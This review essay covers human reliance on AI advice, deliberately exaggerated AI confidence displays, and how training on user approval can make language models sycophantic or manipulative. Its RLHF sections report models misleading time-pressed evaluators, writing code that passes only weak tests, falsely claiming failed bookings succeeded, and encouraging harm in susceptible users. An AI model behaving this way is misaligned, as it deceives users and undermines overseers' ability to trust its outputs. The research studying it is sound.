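They also prove that, with independent tests, the software can do best by showing the same tests every time. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, show that this fails when test results are related. A doctor who always sees X-rays and blood cultures may infer a patient's oxygen level from them, but never learns how much that level matters. The best policy is to vary the tests at first and then settle on one set. In a simple case with two equally useful tests and room for one, alternating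 is better once their correlation exceeds

$$\rho^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta/\alpha^2}}$$

The next patient counts δ times as much as the current one, and each look at a test divides the doctor's error about it by α. With δ = 0.99 and α = 2, the threshold is only about 0.12. Many medical tests are probably more closely related than that.

Both papers are theoretical and assume that people learn the truth about any test they see often enough. The software in them chooses information and doesn't recommend an answer, so neither paper models whether people accept advice.

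### What a one-session trial can miss

Take the earlier example of a doctor who is right 70% of the time and software that is right 80% of the time. On her first day with the software, she accepts 80% of its correct advice (the hit rate) and 30% of its wrong advice (the false-alarm rate), so the joint-accuracy formula gives 85%. Six months later, she accepts 95% of the correct advice and 90% of the wrong advice, and lack of practice has cut her own accuracy to 60%. Joint accuracy falls to 79.6%.

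*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. The last column assumes that doctors without the software stay at 70% and that anyone who gets it for the first time reaches 85%.

| Effect | Comparison at six months | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +15 points |
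| Habituation | Continuous use against first use | −5.4 points |
| Global | Continuous use against no use | +9.6 points |
| Skilling | Software just removed against no use | −10 points |

A one-session trial measures only the immediate effect, so here it would overstate the lasting benefit by more than half. It would also miss the loss of skill, which appears only when the software is unavailable. If people need time to learn a tool, a short trial can instead understate its benefit, and evaluators may reject a tool that would have helped. Of the 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use.

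A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial is designed to measure all four effects. Some doctors always have the software, some never do, some start using it at staggered dates, and some stop at staggered dates. Doctors who start in month six show the immediate effect at that point, and those who stop then show the skilling effect.

A common alternative is to show each doctor the advice on a random selection of cases. This can mislead even in a long trial, because a doctor who sees advice on half her cases develops only part of the habit she would form if she saw it on all of them. If people come to agree with the software more as they use it, the trial's estimate of the global effect is eventually off by

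$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta$$

Here p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the software's accuracy, and β is how much full exposure raises people's chance of agreeing with the software. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 6 points. If people instead grow tired of wrong alerts and start ignoring the software, the trial overstates the benefit.

The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many participants. In simulations of growing agreement, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers when β was 0.2, and about 3,700 when β was 0.05, to estimate the global effect with a smaller typical error than the simpler trial. Few hospitals could run a trial with 3,700 decision-makers alone.

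### Testing a reliance model

To test a reliance model convincingly, researchers would fit it to a group of people, change the AI in the way the model recommends, and measure the same people again after they had time to adjust. They would also need a comparison group whose AI stayed the same, since people's reliance may change anyway. The model would pass if it predicted both groups' later decisions.

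There seems to be no published study that does all of this, though one may exist in such a scattered literature. Several come close:

- Bansal and colleagues followed the same workers through an update, but they didn't fit a reliance model or use one to design the new version.
- Mahmood and colleagues did design an AI around a model of its users, but each participant worked with only one AI.
- Agarwal and colleagues closely predicted the results of new policies, but they tested the predictions on new participants and kept the same AI throughout.

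In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (*Personalising AI Assistance Based on Overreliance Rate in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 2025) found that people learned different strategies for using AI help depending on what help they had seen before. In Noti and Chen's pretrial-release experiment, even people's first estimates, made before they saw any advice, differed with how often they received it. A model fitted under one advising policy may therefore mispredict both people's reliance and their unaided answers under another.

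### Models that are replaced every few months

Language models make the test harder to run. The versions in Sheng and Lu's table came out two to seven months apart, so a new version could easily replace the one being tested before a six-month trial ended. Wang and Baiocchi assume the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial. They add that language models break other assumptions, because the models' answers depend on how users phrase their questions and the models can adapt to each user.

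Users may also not have time to relearn how accurate an AI is before it changes again. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy on elderly patients from 95% to 80%, and a doctor learns the outcomes of 10 such patients a month. In the first month she should expect two errors, but the old version would have made at least two about 9% of the time, so she could easily blame bad luck. After three months she should expect six errors in 30 patients, which would be very unlikely with the old version. By then the developer may have released another update.

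A hospital could shorten this delay without a model of reliance. Before switching, it could run both versions on past cases with known outcomes, calculate the compatibility score for each group of patients, and warn doctors about the groups where the new version most often erred on cases the old version got right. If the developer still offered the old version, the hospital could keep using it until it had warned the doctors.

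Some parts of a person's reliance policy may carry over to an updated AI better than others. What a doctor has learned about the AI's performance on elderly patients applies to one version, but her habit of asking for help when she feels unsure could continue with the next. If so, models that predict reliance from people's own confidence should stay accurate longer than those based on what people know about a particular AI. Researchers could test this by following the same users through two or three releases.

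## Whether an AI should misstate its confidence to improve decisions

People often misread probabilities, so an AI that reports its confidence accurately may not lead them to the best decisions. If doctors ignore a correct diagnosis marked "70% certain" but would accept it at 85%, software that displayed 85% would help more patients, but it would also give doctors a false figure. Researchers have tested whether such exaggeration improves decisions and have looked for honest ways to get the same benefit.

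### Choosing the most useful exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues used their model of how people respond to advice to search for the way of reporting the AI's confidence that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If p is the AI's real confidence in its preferred answer, the reported confidence p′ is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta$$

Neither α nor β can be negative, so the AI never recommends a different answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, it reports its real confidence. Raising α moves the reported confidence further from 50%. With α = 2 and β = 0, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 99%. Raising β increases every reported confidence, especially the low ones. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. When the real confidence is 50%, the first term is zero and the AI reports e/(1 + e), so users never see a confidence below about 73%.

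The search settled on a large β, from which Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that advice is of little use to people until its reported confidence is high enough to make them reconsider. Suppose a doctor is 75% sure of her diagnoses, is right 75% of the time, and follows the software only when its reported confidence is more than 10 points above hers. If the software honestly reports 80%, she ignores advice that is better than her own judgment. If it reports 86% instead, she follows it, and her chance of being right rises to 80%. But if the software's real confidence were 70%, reporting 86% would lower her chance from 75% to 70%.

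### Testing it on people

Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants for each of their four tasks and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They then tested the same formula, without refitting it, on 50 British participants for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher overall with exaggerated advice (8.5 points for dating paintings and 1.7 for recognizing cities). Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

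Another of their experiments suggests that much of the benefit came simply from following the AI more. About 100 people dated paintings with one of four versions of the advice. One version showed the same near-certainty for every answer, so it gave no information about which answers were doubtful. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this version, 28.5 with the optimized one and 19.0 with the original. Each group had only 23 to 28 people.

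Participants were right to follow the AI more because it was more accurate than they were at every task. On paintings, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone. If these participants were told that the AI was about 80% accurate, as those in the original data collection were, its exaggerated confidence partly made up for that understatement.

Participants also had only one session and got no feedback. With feedback, the effect might not last. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with an overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct, but this had fallen to 19% by the last ten of 50 trials. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt and that their study included no experts. They say their method is not suitable for practical use.

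### When misstated confidence does harm

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that exaggerating an AI's confidence made people's decisions worse. In each of two experiments, 126 people decided which of three American cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the second experiment, the researchers also told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

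| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, first experiment | Gain in accuracy, first experiment | Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

As in the earlier study, people followed a more confident AI more often, but here it helped them less. The most likely reason is that this AI was barely more accurate than they were, since people alone were right 65.1% of the time. If errors are independent, only the AI would be right on about 24 photographs in 100, and only the person on about 20. Accepting all the advice would gain 5 points, less than half of what people gained with honest confidence figures. For the paintings, the same calculation gives about 33 cases in 100 where only the AI would be right and about 6 where only the person would be,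 so being willing to accept advice mattered far more than being able to judge it.

The two studies also chose their distortions differently. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted theirs to people's behavior, whereas Li and colleagues raised or lowered the AI's average confidence by 10 points to test the effect. Their results show that a designer can't assume exaggeration is safe, though not that every distortion is harmful. A formula fitted where the AI is far better than its users could worsen decisions where users are nearly as good as the AI.

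Warning people didn't solve the problem. The share who recognized that the AI was overconfident rose from 26% to 74%, and they adopted its advice less often. But they lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before, and so rejected more of the correct ones. Ten practice photographs may have been too few for them to learn how to adjust the AI's confidence figures, as people did in 50 trials in the experiment by Li and Steyvers.

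The best distortion also depends on whether the aim is a good decision now or better judgment later. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. They practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate and were then tested without it. Some had seen the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, and their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. The error hardly changed for people who had seen well-calibrated probabilities or answers without probabilities.

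The cautious figures helped because novices start out overconfident, and a well-calibrated AI that is nearly always right has to be nearly certain most of the time. People became less certain overall but did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes the opposite risk. When overconfident people work with an even more confident AI, their confidence drifts toward the AI's, which makes their calibration worse. Exaggerating an AI's confidence to improve immediate decisions could therefore leave people worse at judging how reliable their own decisions are.

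### A nudge or a deception

Mozannar and colleagues object that the method of Vodrahalli and colleagues "deliberately misleads the human" about the AI's ability. Their own system, IntegrAI, displays its recommendations separately and does not change the AI's output. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, but suggest that changing the stated confidence could be seen as a nudge. Someone who reads "70%" may not grasp how much weight to give it, and a higher figure may help them understand.

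This defense is strongest when the distortion only cancels a known misperception. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested one based on prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

In prospect theory's model of how people perceive probabilities, with γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore reported roughly 90% when the real probability was 79%, so that people would perceive the true figure. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, people's decisions followed these adjusted probabilities more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, though their stated trust did not change. The experiments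 measured how closely decisions tracked the predictions, not whether the decisions were better.

The defense is weaker for a formula that turns 50% confidence into 73%, because its purpose is to change what people do, whether or not they end up with a true belief. People may also use the figure in ways the designer didn't plan for. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the software is less than 75% sure. With α = 1 and β = 1, a real confidence of 55% appears as 77%, so she skips a biopsy she would have ordered had she seen the real figure. She might also repeat the altered figure to her patient. Secretly altering the number would also make it hard to meet the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly.

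Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should ban manipulation of an AI's stated confidence or allow it when the intentions are good. They warn that it could push users into harmful choices when stakes are high or someone has an interest in the outcome. The method used to find the exaggeration that most improves accuracy could also be used to find the one that most increases sales. Although its own results favor a distorted display, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes a stricter rule under which the calibrated probability stays available and accurately disclosed, and any altered version is explicit and serves a stated purpose.

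### Confidence that takes account of the person's own

Confidence figures may be made more useful without being made false. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a person who uses confidence sensibly, becoming more willing to act as her own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that she can still be unable to make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

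Suppose a doctor wants to treat patients who are more likely than not to benefit. The table shows how many patients in each group of 100 would benefit.

| | Software says 40% | Software says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 10 | 75 |
| Doctor is fairly sure | 70 | 45 |

The software is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients marked 40% would benefit, as would 120 of the 200 marked 60%. The doctor's own confidence is informative too. But when she is fairly sure, she should treat the patients marked 40% and not those marked 60%, and she is unlikely to guess this. The best rule gives the right decision for 72.5% of patients, compared with only 70% for the best rule under which she never switches from treating to not treating as confidence rises.

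Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if this can't happen. If h is the person's confidence that the outcome will be positive (here, that treatment will help) and b is the AI's, then

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{positive}\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

Under this condition, a simple threshold rule is optimal: the person acts when the AI's confidence exceeds a cutoff that depends on the person's own confidence. Designers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the software would report 10% or 75% when the doctor is doubtful, and 70% or 45% when she is fairly sure. She could then treat whenever the figure was above 50%. These figures are true and more informative than the original ones. However, the doctor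 has to state her own confidence before she sees the software's, and the designer needs outcomes for many cases at each level.

Unlike the aligned specialist of Amin and colleagues, which repeats people's own answers, the AI here may contradict a confident doctor, as it does when it reports 45%.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested whether alignment matters in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

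That comparison changed what people saw, which a designer usually can't do. When the researchers instead recalibrated the AI for the worst-aligned group, players chose the best guess only about 2 points more often. The procedure removed less than half of the largest alignment error, so a better one might help more. So far, the honest method has shown a smaller benefit than exaggeration did in the British sample, though the tasks were very different.

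Alignment might also make an AI easier to learn to use. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compare the total value a learner loses before finding the best rule. If the person has H levels of confidence, the AI has B, and there are T cases, the loss grows at least as fast as the first expression below in the worst case, but no faster than the second under perfect alignment:

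$$\sqrt{H\,B\,T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{H\,T\log T}$$

A doctor who has four levels of confidence and uses software that shows 100 different percentages would face 400 combinations. With aligned software, she needs to learn only four cutoffs. The theory assumes that she eventually finds out the right decision in every case. It also describes how an algorithm learns, and people may learn differently.

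### How language models word their uncertainty

Language models usually express confidence in words, which nobody has calibrated as carefully as a classifier's percentages, but the wording still affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. In every language tested, they relied more on replies that expressed strong confidence than on those that expressed weak or moderate confidence.

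*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found only a weak connection between how confidently a model worded an answer and whether the answer was right. Answers with a hedge, such as "I think", were wrong 64.0% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time. But the models hedged so rarely that a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed 75.3% of the errors. When a question lacked necessary context and the models answered it without asking for clarification, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 5.7% of the time.

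A chatbot can therefore overstate its confidence even if nobody designed it to. Unlike the exaggeration that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested, this kind isn't tuned to improve people's decisions. Making models hedge more often would help only if they hedged mainly when they were wrong, because hedging equally on all answers would lead people to reject right answers too.

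## Whether AI systems trained on user approval learn to increase reliance

Chatbots may sound more confident than they should partly because people reward confidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites evidence that people often approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This training gives an AI the kind of incentive to influence people that earlier sections described in theory.

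Four claims each need their own evidence: that approval rewards agreement, that training on approval produces manipulation, that users then rely on the AI more, and that they end up worse off. For example, users might prefer flattery, but developers might still train models not to give it.

### Whether approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The tests date from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

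Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who used the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

However, the critical version was harsh. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The experiment therefore shows that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

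Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern held across subject areas. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

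### What happened when OpenAI added users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

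Suppose a reply earns 1 point for a thumbs-up and w points for being correct, and the user is wrong about something. Agreeing gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time, and correcting the user gets one 50% of the time. Agreeing then earns 0.8 points on average and correcting earns 0.5 + w, so training favors correction only if w is above 0.3. A developer could set w below 0.3 and reward flattery without meaning to.

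The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects. But it shows that user approval can mislead a developer both in training a model and in deciding whether to release it. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

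### What models learn from approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human judgments makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained to predict human judgments, either of this kind of task or of general chatbot conversations. For the programs, the reward came from passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three tests.

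Paid evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgments, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
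| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The answers became more convincing but hardly more correct. After training, the models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. This is good evidence that training on approval can lead a model to increase overreliance, because real people judged the outputs. But the evaluators had little time, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

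Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more deliberate-looking manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. It learned different behavior in each of four settings:

- When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.
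- When a user in a therapy-style chat wanted to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them.
- When a user was unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When a user raised a political subject, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The model almost always behaved well at the start, but these behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from clues in the conversation and treated the rest appropriately.

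Training on user approval would favor harmful encouragement aimed only at susceptible users. Suppose such encouragement raises approval from 40% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible, but lowers it from 70% to 10% among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would cut average approval from 69.4% to 11.6%, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it to 70.4%. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would then find only about two with harmful encouragement.

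The simulated users are the main weakness of this study. Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad behavior, and they acknowledge that the setting with uncertain users was unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward such behavior in their ratings. The same behavior appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Neither study shows a model learning to give up immediate approval in order to increase reliance. Wen and colleagues rewarded single answers, and Williams and colleagues mostly rewarded conversations of one or two turns. When they tried rewarding up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. They attribute this to the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

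Sharma and colleagues later tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, took 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best. If a share p of the replies to a prompt is disempowering, the chance of picking one from N replies is

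$$P(\text{disempowering})=\begin{cases}p & \text{if the scores ignore this quality}\\ p^{N} & \text{if the scores always count against it}\end{cases}$$

With p = 0.9 and N = 32, these chances are 90% and about 3%. In the test, choosing from more replies didn't change the rate much, so the average result resembled indifference. This is less alarming than the simulated-user results, but such a preference model wouldn't train the behavior away either. The prompts were artificial, and the test didn't cover the rest of Claude's training.

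### Whether users come to rely more

People who discussed their conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher than those who used the critical one. This supports the idea that agreement builds reliance, but participants were only stating an intention after a single conversation, and people often don't follow through on such intentions.

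Sharma and colleagues found that some users relied heavily on Claude, asking for guidance before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Loneliness or illness may have led these people to rely on Claude, regardless of what its training rewarded.

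In the rated conversations, signs of disempowerment and of conditions that may worsen it, such as dependence and distress, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which suggests that the new models weren't the only cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

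The study examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't show whether individual people came to rely on Claude more. It also had no comparison group using a model trained on different rewards. A developer could fill both gaps by randomly assigning users a model trained with or without approval ratings and tracking how often they check its advice over several months. Measuring only how often they use the model would not be enough, since people may reasonably use a model more if its advice is better.

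### Whether users end up worse off

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in a dispute, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

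Some of these people may have been right not to apologize. In the two experiments with hypothetical disputes, forum readers had judged that the person was at fault, so sycophancy plausibly made participants' judgment worse. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, and the critical chatbot may have made some people accept blame they didn't deserve.

The best figures for ordinary use come from 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming an imagined conspiracy against them. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Even at that low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about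 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Most of these figures describe risk, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018%. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice often don't go back to say so.

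Users' ratings were a poor guide to these harms. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, often because the users had expressed regret, but conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs got more. Training on these ratings would therefore penalize harms that users noticed but could reward harms they didn't.

### What AI can do when someone tells it to persuade

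Persuasion experiments show how much a system could influence people if training gave it that aim. They can't show whether training on user approval produces the aim, because the systems they test are instructed to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

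*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, depending on whether it was told to argue for or against it. Participants also reported more trust in AI when it had argued for the theory than when it had argued against it.

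Models seem much less persuasive when they aren't told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's political positions when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they answered normally.

Covert persuasion also had little effect in the longest test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

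The researchers conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people have a persuasive conversation with it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world.

This is reassuring about political opinion, but less so about advice. A person who asks an AI whether to leave a partner has already raised the subject, so the AI doesn't need to wait for it to come up. The covert chatbot also argued against what people believed, whereas a sycophantic one tells them what they want to hear. The trial measured opinions about a policy, not how much people came to depend on the chatbot.

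### Remedies and what developers do now

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced harmful behavior only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The models' scores on standard safety tests improved anyway, which could give a developer false confidence.

Another remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to discourage people from traveling, for example by mentioning bad weather. Training still rewarded it for avoiding bad ratings, so it learned a subtler way to do so.

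The problem is also difficult to detect after training. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers deliberately planted, but it did no better than chance at finding the misleading answers that training had produced in Wen and colleagues' models.

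Direct instructions can help when the problem is false information. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Correcting the false claims afterward also reversed their effect. But an accuracy rule wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering someone with selected true statements.

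Users can protect themselves to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief education helps. Telling users that a reply came from an AI seems to help less. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Participants thought less of the reply when they believed it came from an AI, but sycophancy affected their judgment just as much. A less friendly tone did not change that effect either.

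After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and to the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. These 2025 commitments don't show how well the changes worked. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Developers could keep that benefit with less risk by having staff examine the failures that bad ratings reveal, without rewarding the model for good ratings.

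Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, write in their 2026 paper that developers now often add training data generated from written principles for how a model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central part. In their preference-model test, the 32 replies sometimes included better ones, and a reward that scored those higher could have selected them.

Such a reward would need to distinguish taking over a decision from giving the help someone asked for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. Some people who ask an AI to write a difficult message know what they want to say and only need the words. An adviser that answered them with questions about their values would encourage less reliance but also be less useful.
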